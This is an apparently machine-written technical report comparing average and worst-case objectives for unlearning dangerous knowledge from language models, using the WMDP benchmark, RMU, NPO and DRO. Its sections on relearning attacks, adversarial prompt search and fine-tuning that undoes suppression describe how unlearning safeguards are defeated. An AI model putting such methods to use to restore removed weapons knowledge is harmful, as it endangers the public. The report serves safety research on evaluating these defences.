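# Worst-case and average objectives for removing dangerous capabilities from language models

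## What average and worst-case unlearning objectives are

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. In a large language model, the knowledge to remove might be a person's private details or instructions for making a biological weapon. Developers specify this knowledge with a *forget set* of examples, usually passages of text or questions paired with answers. A second collection, the *retain set*, represents the knowledge the model should keep. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most removal requests concern particular pieces of text, and the reasons are privacy, copyright or safety.

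Retraining a model from scratch without the forget set would remove that data's influence, but this is usually too expensive for a language model. Researchers instead train the existing model a little further and treat the *retrained model* as the standard that the result should match. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, likewise aim for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. This standard suits privacy better than it suits weapons, because a model that never read one chapter on pathogens might still piece together much of its content from the rest of its training data, and a developer worried about misuse wants that gone too.

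Training works by lowering a number, so researchers combine the two aims, forgetting and keeping, in one objective:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The *forget loss* is high when the model still performs well on the forget set. The *retain loss* is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which is high when the model has lost something it should have kept. λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives this as the typical form of the objective, with each loss averaged over its own set.

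Giving the retain term more weight can also improve forgetting. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight while training a model to forget a tenth of the authors in TOFU, a benchmark built from invented biographies of 200 authors, with twenty questions about each. General ability rose steadily with the weight. Forgetting improved as the weight went from 0 to 2, but had worsened again by 5. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of a sensible answer while the forget term removes the facts in it.

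Because the forget term is an average, it can be low even when the model can still produce a few of the targeted answers almost as well as before. A *worst-case objective* gives those answers extra weight, or counts only them, and leaves the retain term unchanged.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Ordinary training minimises −log p, a number that is high when the model does *not* know the answer. Unlearning needs the opposite sign, so that a high forget loss means that the knowledge remains and training pushes the loss down. The simplest forget loss with that property is

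log p

This method is called *gradient ascent* because it increases the ordinary training loss on the forget set, which lowers the probability the model assigns to that data. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) treats this as the standard approach, and uses the name GradDiff for gradient ascent with a retain term added.

Because log p has no lower bound, its average can fall more from a useless change than from a useful one. Lowering the probability of an answer the model has already forgotten from 0.02 to one in ten billion reduces its log p by about 19. Lowering the probability of an answer the model still gives from 0.90 to 0.02 reduces its log p by 3.8. The second change is the purpose of unlearning, but the first reduces the average five times as much.

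The training steps make matters worse. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple linear classifier, each step of gradient ascent moves the weights for the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The factor is 0.98 for an answer at 0.02 and 0.10 for an answer at 0.90, so the update is almost ten times larger for the answer the model has already mostly forgotten. Because the steps don't shrink as p falls, the model keeps moving away from where it started. For a logistic-regression model, they prove that this distance grows linearly with the number of steps. On the TOFU task of removing 1% of the authors, forgetting was best after the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. General ability drops towards zero and the model writes gibberish, an outcome Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

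Their remedy is *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

(2/γ) log(1 + (p/p₀)^γ)

Here γ is a positive number that controls how sharply the loss flattens out. (Zhang and colleagues write β for it, a letter that DRO needs for something else.) The NPO loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by

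2p^γ / (p^γ + p₀^γ)

which equals 1 at the start, when p = p₀, and shrinks as the answer disappears. Suppose that p₀ was 0.90 and γ is 1. For an answer now at 0.02 the multiplier is about 0.04, and the push in the linear classifier drops from 0.98 to 0.04. The surviving answer at 0.90 keeps its push of 0.10 and so gets the larger share. With γ at 0.1 the multiplier is still 0.81, and as γ goes to zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In the logistic-regression setting, the model under NPO drifts only logarithmically with the number of steps.

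So NPO gives relatively more weight to the answers that survive, but it is still an average objective. The multiplier for each answer depends only on that answer's own probability, now and before unlearning. If nine answers have been removed and one remains, NPO lowers the multipliers for the nine but does not raise the multiplier for the one.

### Ten questions and two models

Suppose a forget set has ten questions. After unlearning, model A gives the correct answer with probability 0.02 on nine of them and 0.90 on the tenth. Model B gives the correct answer with probability 0.15 on all ten. The two models do equally well on the retain set. If the forget loss is the probability of a correct answer, model A has the lower average loss (0.108 versus 0.15), while model B has the lower worst-case loss (0.15 versus 0.90).

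The usual objectives all take a weighted sum of the same ten losses, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. They differ in which weightings they allow, and an objective's value is the largest weighted sum that any allowed weighting can produce. Model B's weighted sum is always 0.15 because its ten losses are all 0.15. Model A's is 0.02 + 0.88w, where w is the weight on the surviving answer. Model B therefore does better under any objective that allows w to exceed about 0.148, compared with 0.10 under equal weighting.

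The *mean* allows only equal weights. A scores 0.108 and B scores 0.15, so A does better. The *maximum* allows any weights, so the full weight can fall on the worst answer. A then scores 0.90, and B does better.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. In terms of weights, no example may receive more than 1/α times its equal share. With α at 10% and ten questions, CVaR coincides with the maximum: 0.90 for A against 0.15 for B. With α at 50% it averages A's five worst answers and gives 0.196. Only when α reaches 70% does the surviving answer get diluted enough, at 0.146, for A to win again. CVaR can also be written as a minimum over a threshold η,

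η + (1/α) × mean of max(loss − η, 0)

which spares the programmer from sorting the losses to find the worst ones.

The *group maximum* requires dividing the forget set into groups beforehand, for instance by topic. It allows only weightings that are equal within one group and zero outside it, so its value is the mean loss of the worst group. Training to minimize this value is called *group DRO*. Whether A or B scores better depends on the division, because averaging over a large group can mask a surviving answer, much as averaging over the whole set does. If A's surviving answer is in a group of five, that group averages 0.196 and B scores better. If the same answer is in a group of seven, the average is 0.146, which is below B's, so A scores better.

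The most general member of the family is *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which minimises the expected loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data within a stated set. That set is the *uncertainty set*. A common choice is a ball around equal weights, with distance measured by an *f-divergence*. For n examples with weights w₁ to wₙ, the ball contains every weighting for which

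mean of f(n·wᵢ) ≤ ρ

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and ρ is the radius. Equal weights make every n·wᵢ equal to 1, so they sit at the centre with divergence zero. Taking f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence in the form that Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use.

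For the chi-squared ball, the worst weighted sum is the mean plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses, provided the radius ρ is small enough that no weight hits zero. The standard deviation for A is 0.264, so a radius of 0.1 gives A a value of 0.226. B already ranks ahead of A at a radius of 0.013. At a radius of 4.5, the ball contains every possible weighting of ten examples, so the objective becomes the maximum loss.

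CVaR fits the same scheme. Duchi and Namkoong show that its uncertainty set consists of all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data, so CVaR is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of that size. Unlike the group maximum, it can be computed without knowing the groups. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that if the smallest group has share α, the group maximum is at most CVaR at α, which is at most the chi-squared objective with radius ½(1/α − 1)². Reducing either CVaR or the chi-squared objective therefore lowers the upper bound on every group's loss, whether or not the groups are labelled. It also pushes down the loss on mislabelled or corrupt examples when that loss is high, which is a weakness of the whole family of objectives.

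### The temperature

With the KL divergence, practitioners often drop the fixed radius and subtract a charge of β for every unit of divergence from equal weights. The best reweighting then has a closed form, with weights proportional to exp(loss/β), and the objective becomes

β log( mean of exp(loss/β) )

*BalDRO* (Shao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies this objective to unlearning in language models. As the *temperature* β grows, the weights even out and the objective approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches the maximum.

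At β = 2, the surviving answer gets a weight of 0.147, hardly more than its equal share, and model A scores 0.128, which beats B's 0.15. At β = 0.1, the surviving answer gets 99.9% of the weight, and the weighted loss is 0.899. Subtracting the penalty of 0.229 for moving so far from equal weights gives A a score of 0.670, so B wins easily. The two models tie at a β of about 1.04.

| Objective | Weight on A's surviving answer | Model A | Model B |
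|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.15 |
| CVaR, worst 70% | 0.143 | 0.146 | 0.15 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.15 |
| CVaR, worst 10%, equal to the maximum | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.15 |
| Chi-squared ball, ρ = 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.15 |
| KL, β = 2 | 0.147 | 0.128 | 0.15 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.670 | 0.15 |

The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the loss. If we write the same probabilities as percentages and keep β at 2, A's losses become 2 and 90, and its score becomes 85.4, close to its maximum of 90. On the original scale, the same β gave a score close to the mean. CVaR avoids this problem because "the worst 10%" refers to the same answers in any units.

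Changing the forget loss can also change which model does better. With log p as the loss and β = 1, the KL objective equals the logarithm of the mean probability, so it ranks models as the mean probability does, and A does better. With p as the loss and the same β, A scores 0.152 and B does slightly better. A published value of β therefore applies to another method only if that method uses the same forget loss.

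Coarse grading can remove the disagreement between mean and tail. If each answer scores 1 when the model gives it more often than not and 0 otherwise, A has one failure in ten and B has none, so even the mean favours B. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that with yes-or-no losses like this, DRO over an f-divergence ball ranks models in the same order as the mean until the worst-case loss reaches 1. When every failure counts the same, the worst weighting can only move weight from successes to failures, and the resulting increase in loss depends only on the number of failures. A worst-case objective therefore needs a graded loss to rank models differently from the mean.

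All of these objectives train the model in the same way. Each step computes the loss of every example, finds the least favourable weights, and updates the model using the weighted sum of the individual gradients. Duchi and Namkoong give this formula for the f-divergence ball, and Hu and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which an adversary sets the weights and a learner responds. The adversary can only reweight existing examples, so it cannot change what counts as forgetting for an example or put weight on a question outside the forget set.

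### Where tail objectives come from, and why they might suit unlearning

Planning for the worst case is an old idea in statistics. A biography hosted by the University of St Andrews credits Abraham Wald, a founder of statistical decision theory, with the principle of minimising the maximum risk and the notion of a least favourable distribution. It also notes some disagreement about how much the principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work. Wald later named a paper after the principle, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945).

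A pure maximum is often too cautious to be useful, and much of the later work tries to soften it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Balls around the observed data, the kind of uncertainty set in the ten-question example, came into use around 2013. They are attractive because their radius is adjustable. A radius of zero gives the ordinary average, and increasing it gradually moves the objective toward the worst case.

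CVaR comes from finance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) proposed it as a replacement for value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with, say, 90% probability. Value at risk does not measure how large losses get beyond that point. Model A's losses are at or below 0.02 for nine questions in ten, so its 90% value at risk is 0.02, which does not reflect the surviving answer. CVaR averages the losses beyond that point and gives 0.90. The paper also introduced the threshold formula, which keeps the problem convex whenever the underlying loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one. A language model's loss is not convex in its weights, so that guarantee does not carry over to unlearning.

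Duchi and Namkoong brought the ideas to machine learning to address a different concern, that the data a model is used on will differ from its training data. In one of their simulations, about 95% of the 2,000 training points followed a simple rule and the rest followed a different one. Models trained with DRO had smaller errors at the 90th percentile than an ordinary model, but slightly larger errors on average. This tradeoff is common, and it is worth making only if the tail matters more than the average.

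The mean describes the risk from someone who draws questions at random from the forget set. Someone looking for a weapon recipe would instead try questions until one works, and if each question can lead to the same dangerous capability, one surviving answer may be enough. In that case, the relevant measure is the tail, meaning the questions on which unlearning worked least well. If the harm adds up answer by answer, as it might with leaked lines from a novel, the mean is the more sensible measure.

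Model B has a weakness even when the questioner is determined, because language models usually sample their answers and asking again can produce a different one. If each question is asked ten times, model B has about an 80% chance of answering it correctly at least once, compared with about 18% for each of model A's nine forgotten questions. A questioner who can recognise a correct answer would expect to collect eight answers from B and fewer than three from A. The worst-case objective correctly penalises A for the question it still answers, but B's loss of 0.15 is low only if the threat is a single attempt. If the threat is ten attempts, the loss should be the probability of at least one success in ten. On that measure, A's worst loss is still higher than B's, at 100% compared with 80%, but its mean loss is far lower.

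Suppose that the standard for comparison, a model retrained without the ten answers, would still guess each with probability 0.15. Then B matches the standard exactly. A fails on one question through *under-forgetting*, which leaves target knowledge in place, and on the other nine through *over-forgetting*, which means lowering an answer's probability more than removal requires. None of the objectives above penalizes over-forgetting, because each always counts a lower forget loss as better.

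### Four things a worst case can range over

The phrase "worst-case unlearning" has more than one meaning in the literature, because a worst case can be the worst of several different things.

It can be the worst of the *examples* in the forget set, as with the surviving answer in model A.

The worst case can be taken over the wordings of a question. Each example then has a set of paraphrases, translations or disguised versions, and its loss is the highest loss over that set. Model B might give each answer with probability 0.15 when the question is asked as written, but give one of them with probability 0.90 when its question is asked in another language. Reweighting the ten original questions would not reveal this, because the translated question is not among them. Zhang and colleagues name adversarial prompts as a harder scenario on which NPO still needed testing.

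A third option is to take the worst case over a set of *perturbations of the model*, keeping the forget set and the wording fixed. The knowledge must then stay hidden after any small change to the model's weights or internal activations. Such a change can represent later fine-tuning or deliberate tampering.

The worst case can also concern the choice of forget set. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) searches the training data for the subset that is hardest for an unlearning method to erase. An inner problem unlearns the current subset, and an outer problem changes the subset so that as much of its influence as possible remains after unlearning. This is mainly a way to test methods, because a developer who must remove a particular body of weapons knowledge cannot choose the forget set.

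A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The rest of this report is mainly about the worst case over examples, because there the average and worst-case objectives use the same losses, so any difference in outcome comes from how they weight those losses.

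## Weapons knowledge and the WMDP benchmark: which remaining knowledge matters

The usual test of whether a model has unlearned weapons knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cyber security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with an unlearning method called RMU. Researchers report the share of all questions that a model still answers correctly. This average is a weak measure of hazard, and looking only at the worst-forgotten questions does not improve it when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

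### The questions

Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemical security. Another version of the paper counts 4,157. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

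Publishing questions that directly test dangerous weapons knowledge would help people who want to misuse it. Li and colleagues therefore asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. They take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

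The WMDP Benchmark also tests whether its public biosecurity questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, using a private set of 122 questions that were removed as too sensitive to release. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the two averages move together. But with only 122 questions, chance alone shifts the accuracy by about four points, so three or four surviving answers of the most hazardous kind could not be distinguished from chance variation.

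### How RMU works

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of an answer, whereas RMU scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. RMU picks one early layer, draws a random direction u once, and trains the model so that every token of hazardous text lands on the same point, c·u:

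forget loss = average over documents of (average over tokens of ‖activation − c·u‖²)

The constant c sets the size of the new activations. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing activations that are much larger than usual. The retain loss is the same kind of average, but it is taken over Wikipedia text and its target is the original model's activations instead of c·u. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two below it.

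The squared error avoids the main fault of gradient ascent. Its gradient for each token is proportional to the distance between the token's activation and the target, so tokens that have not moved get the largest gradient and tokens at the target get none. The squared error also cannot fall below zero, so damaging a token further once it has reached the target does not reduce the loss. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits the loss into two parts: the squared distance between the mean activation and the target, and the spread of the activations around their mean. The spread is zero only when every token has the same activation, so a token that has not moved still adds to the loss. But the loss is an average, so one unmoved token in a thousand adds only a thousandth of its squared distance from the target.

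Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) observe in *SHRED* that the facts in a passage are mostly in its least predictable tokens, such as names, dates and technical terms, while the rest is grammar and stock phrases. RMU gives every token equal weight when it averages over them.

RMU also never trains on the questions. Its forget set for biology consists of the research papers from which the experts generated questions, and its forget set for cyber security consists of passages from GitHub. Li and colleagues chose this to see whether a method could remove a whole field of knowledge from limited samples. A worst-case version of RMU would give extra weight to the papers whose activations had moved least. But a developer could not tell whether those papers were the ones behind the questions that the model still answers, because there is no public record of which question came from which paper, as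 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Accuracy from 2024 to 2026

The original results, in per cent before and after RMU, were:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The best of three rival methods on Zephyr-7B lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, by seven points. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

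Near-chance accuracy on WMDP has since become routine. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B, and their average WMDP scores are all about 26%, within half a point of one another. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, this lowers WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU accuracy from 58.9% to 58.1%.

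The stronger recent results come from training the unlearned model further. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that originally scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio. RMU cut this to 44.1%, but 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning brought it back to 78.3%. With REX, the paper's own method, the score started at 32.4% and rose only to 42.8%. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) combines NPO with a defence against retraining, and reports 26% on WMDP-Bio after three passes of relearning, or 36% when the attacker has 60 relearning samples. The two attacks differ too much in size to rank the methods, but accuracy measured straight after unlearning would not have shown either result.

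### What an accuracy near chance can hide

Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on biology after RMU. This could mean that the model knows very little about every question. It could equally mean that the model still knows 105 of the 1,273 answers perfectly and guesses the rest, because 105 correct answers plus a quarter of the other 1,168 also comes to 31.2%. In the first case the model is nearly harmless, as far as this test goes, but in the second it might be as dangerous as before, depending on which 105 answers it still knows.

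A second problem with the scale is that some of the questions are easy to answer without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. They also gave three language models the four options without the question, and all three picked the correct option for 405 questions, or 32% of the biology set.

They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove documents with biothreat vocabulary. These filtered models come close to the retrained model that unlearning tries to match.

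| Model | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered model read almost none of the target material and still scores 40% on WMDP. Shkabrii and colleagues set the target at 25%, as if a model without the knowledge could only guess. Going by O'Brien and colleagues' evidence, a model that scores 26% has also lost test-taking habits that require no knowledge of pathogens, so it has forgotten too much by the standard of a retrained model. Ranked by accuracy, the filtered model would also look less safe than Zephyr-7B after RMU. Yet it resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and RMU resists very little. The base models differ, so the comparison is loose, but I would not expect a better-matched one to show that accuracy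 is a good measure of safety.

### Why the worst tenth always scores 100%

A natural response is to ignore the average and look at the tail. Give a question a forget loss of 1 if the model picks the correct option and 0 if it does not. The mean of these losses is the accuracy, which is how *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) defines it. Call it a, and sort the questions from worst forgotten to best. The ones come first and the zeros after them. If a is at least α, the worst fraction α contains nothing but ones. If a is smaller, the ones fill a share a/α of it. Hence

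CVaR at α = min(1, a/α)

At 27% accuracy, the unlearned model scores 100% on its worst 10% of questions, because the worst questions are those it answers correctly. The original model and random guessing also score 100%. A lower score would require accuracy below 10%, which a model could hardly reach without recognising the correct options and avoiding them. Widening the tail to α = 50% only rescales the average, so accuracies of 27% and 31% become 54% and 62%.

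A 2018 theorem by Hu and colleagues on yes-or-no losses shows that this holds for every f-divergence ball, not only for CVaR. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, for example, accuracies of 27% and 31.2% become worst-case values of 0.469 and 0.519, which keeps the two models in the same order. From a radius of about 1.35 upwards, both values are exactly 1, so the measure no longer distinguishes the models.

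A tail measure needs graded scores, which are not hard to obtain. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) records accuracy and a graded score called the *logit margin*, which is how far the model's raw score for the correct option exceeds the scores of the other options. O'Brien and colleagues hide the options and compute the probability of each answer separately, adjusted for length. They then count only whether the correct answer ranked first, but the probabilities would serve as graded scores. A less demanding method is to ask each question with its options in all 24 possible orders and record how often the model answers correctly. One could also ask about each fact in several wordings and score it by the wording that reveals the most knowledge.

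A graded loss is needed in evaluation as well as in training. Hu and colleagues also prove that, for models that output a single number, ordinary average training with some steeper loss could settle on any solution that DRO training settles on. The resulting model may be robust on the graded loss but not in its right-or-wrong decisions, so a developer who trains on the tail and then reports accuracy may miss a real benefit.

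The theorem does not apply to accuracy by topic, because the adversary can no longer pick out individual correct answers. WMDP-Bio has six topics, one of which contains 152 of the 1,520 questions in the longer version of the benchmark. A model could score 87% on that topic, guess on all the others, and average 31.2%. Measuring accuracy on the worst topic would reveal this, but looking at the worst individual questions would not, at least when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

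Graded scores reintroduce another problem. The filtered model does much better on the shortcut questions than on the rest, so those questions would probably be concentrated in the high-scoring tail of any well-unlearned model. A worst-case objective would then focus on questions that hardly test biology, much as DRO can focus too heavily on outliers in other data.

### Routes and steps

Whether the tail is the right thing to measure depends on how remaining knowledge leads to harm. The numbers below illustrate this. They are invented, do not describe a real procedure, and assume that the model's successes are independent.

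Suppose that any one of five routes leads to the same harmful end. The model supplies what one route needs with probability 0.9, and what each of the others needs with probability 0.02. The chance that at least one route works is 0.91. If the model instead supplied what each route needs with probability 0.2, the mean probability would be slightly higher, but the chance that at least one works would fall to 0.67. In the first case, most of the risk comes from the route the model remembers best, so a worst-case objective correctly targets that route. The maximum can still understate the danger when there are many weak routes. Twenty routes at 0.15 each give a 96% chance that at least one works.

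Now suppose that there is a single route with five steps, and that it fails if any step is missing. The probabilities multiply.

| | Five steps at 0.5 | Four steps at 0.9, one at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.724 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance of all five steps from the model | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| The same, with a 5% chance of finding each missing step elsewhere | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| The same, with a 30% chance | 0.116 | 0.235 |

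If the model is the only source of information, the second model is safer despite its higher mean and maximum, because thoroughly removing knowledge of one step protects the whole chain. A worst-case objective would needlessly target the four steps at 0.9.

The mean of log p, which is the gradient ascent loss, ranks these two models correctly because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It is −0.69 for the first model and −0.87 for the second. Lowering an answer's probability from 0.02 to one in ten billion makes a task almost impossible if it depends on a chain of steps that includes that answer, though it does little when each answer matters separately.

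As the table shows, a 5% chance of finding a missing step in a book or from a colleague is enough to reverse that conclusion, because a person using the second model needs outside help with only one step and the model supplies most of the others. Dependence between the steps supports the original conclusion. If the first model tends to know all five steps or none, perhaps because it learned them from the same handbook, its chance rises towards 0.5, while the second model's cannot exceed 0.02 without outside help.

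Real threats probably combine the two patterns, with several routes that each take several steps. The matching objective would average log p within each route and then take the maximum across routes. This group maximum requires a map from questions to routes. Publishing such a map would itself be hazardous, and WMDP omits one by design.

### Weighting by harm

DRO gives extra weight to questions the model still answers, whether or not anyone could do harm with the answers. Alternatively, experts could weight each question in advance by how much its answer would help an attacker, and the objective would be to minimise the weighted mean. In the ten-question example, model B does better only if model A's one surviving answer has more than about 14.8% of the weight. If experts judge that this answer accounts for 5% of the total harm, A is the safer model.

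An unweighted average also weights harms, perhaps unintentionally, because each part of an attack counts in proportion to its number of questions. Li and colleagues wrote more questions about the parts that worried them more. In the longer version of WMDP-Cyber, 1,455 of the 2,225 questions (65%) concern finding vulnerabilities and turning them into weapons, which they describe as frequently the hardest part of an attack. Only 21 concern reconnaissance, so a model that forgot everything about reconnaissance and nothing else would lower its average by less than one percentage point.

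It is possible to combine harm with loss. In the KL version of DRO, the adversary can start from the experts' weights instead of equal ones, and the least favourable weights are then proportional to

harm weight × exp(loss/β)

Suppose that model A's surviving answer has a harm weight of 1%. At a temperature of 2, it gets 1.5% of the weight, which is still close to the experts' judgement. At 0.1, it gets 98.5%, and their judgement hardly matters. Only a harm weight of exactly zero keeps a question's share of the weight low at every temperature.

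Some of the WMDP questions a model can still answer after unlearning may deserve zero weight. One WMDP-Bio question asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza copies its genome, which any virology course covers. Knowledge like this tends to survive unlearning because so much ordinary text supports it. A worst-case objective counts it as a persistent hazard, but removing it means damaging the model's knowledge of related science.

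Even an average objective damages knowledge close to the target. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered overall MMLU accuracy by only one point, but Li and colleagues report that accuracy dropped greatly in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the target. They suggest using a retain set from the same field to reduce this damage, yet they also found that RMU worked better with a retain set on unrelated topics, because a closer one can teach the model the forgotten material again. Stronger forgetting can lower general accuracy much further. In *SAUL*'s comparison, one method designed to resist relearning scored 41.4% on MMLU, while *SAUL* scored 54.2% at nearly the same WMDP accuracy. No clear line separates the hazardous knowledge from the science, so somebody has to decide which answers are worth losing, which loss-based weights can't determine.

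### Removing knowledge or suppressing it

All the measures so far are based on a model's answers to questions. A model may answer badly because the information is gone from its weights, or because it was trained not to reveal information the weights still contain, which is usually called *suppression*.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU does more than suppress knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cyber security question. The original model answered within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They acknowledged that RMU would not stop someone with the weights from retraining the model.

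Later work has shown that very little retraining can restore some of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, fine-tuned an RMU model on ten samples from the forget set, and its accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose to 48.4%, compared with 64.6% before unlearning. Ten samples can't teach a model hundreds of facts about pathogens, so the model must have retained most of the recovered knowledge through unlearning.

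A more careful version of this test uses separate facts for retraining and scoring. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) applies unlearning to all the facts, retrains the model on 80% of them for 100 epochs, and scores it on the other 20%. If the facts are independent, retraining on some cannot teach the model the others, so any recovery on the held-out facts comes from knowledge that unlearning left in place. This strict test seems the relevant one for a model with public weights. Even after perfect removal, a little related training might help the model infer missing knowledge, but an attacker could recover that knowledge the same way.

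The case for removal is strongest for such models, because anyone can fine-tune them and nobody can recall them. The most direct method is to filter the training data. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering takes less than 1% of the training compute, but it requires training from scratch and depends on the filter catching the right documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead reserves some of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject during the original training, so that developers can remove them later. What the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text also ends up mostly in these parameters. REX does something similar to a finished model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B consists partly of many small subnetworks, or experts, only a few of which process each token. REX adds new experts, trains only these on hazardous text, trains the old ones to work without them, and then deletes the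 new ones. The rise to 42.8% suggests that this doesn't remove all the hazardous knowledge, and Jin and colleagues still apply RMU lightly to remove what remains in the old parameters.

Suppression partly makes up for the limits of removal. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a suppression method that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this, but ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid that protection. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against several attacks better than either method alone. None of the defenses they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer.

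Much knowledge of cyber attacks is also useful to defenders, so Li and colleagues propose that developers give approved users the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. REX allows for both versions, since the developer can keep the added experts for authorised users. If people can reach a model only through a company's servers and cannot fine-tune it, suppression may well be enough, provided that it covers every dangerous answer and every way of asking for it.

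Changing how much each forget-set example counts does not help distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. A suppressed answer has a low probability, so it counts as forgotten under both the mean and the maximum. To detect suppression with a tail objective, a developer has to change the loss itself, for instance by scoring each question after a fixed amount of retraining on other questions and taking the worst score.

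## Privacy tests that examine each forgotten example separately

Privacy researchers already score forgotten examples one at a time. A good average over everybody's records doesn't help someone who asked a company to delete their record from a model if that record remains. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, tested several unlearning methods this way at Google DeepMind. They found that methods tuned for average success leave many examples exposed, and that the tests then in common use mostly miss this.

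### Membership inference and U-LiRA

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues frame it as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set, and flips a coin to pick either a forgotten example or one the model never saw. An adversary who knows the training and unlearning methods then guesses which kind was picked. If unlearning worked as well as retraining, the adversary would be right half the time.

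A *population* test applies one rule to every example, such as counting an example as forgotten if its loss is above some cutoff. This ignores that some examples are harder than others. A classifier may recognise an ordinary photograph of a dog with near certainty even if it was never trained on that photograph, and it may be unsure about an unusual one that it was trained on.

*U-LiRA*, the test that Hayes and colleagues adapted from an earlier likelihood-ratio attack called LiRA, fits a separate rule to each example. The tester trains many *shadow models*, whose training data the tester controls. Some of them learned the example and then unlearned it, and others never had it. The tester records the score s = log(p/(1 − p)) that each shadow model gives the example, where p is the probability of the correct label, and fits a normal curve to each of the two collections of scores. For the model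 under test, the tester then computes

likelihood ratio = N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(s; μ₀, σ₀²)

where μ₁ and σ₁ describe the models that unlearned the example, and μ₀ and σ₀ those that never saw it. A ratio above 1 means the example was probably in the training data. If both curves are accurate, no other test based on this score catches more members at the same rate of false alarms.

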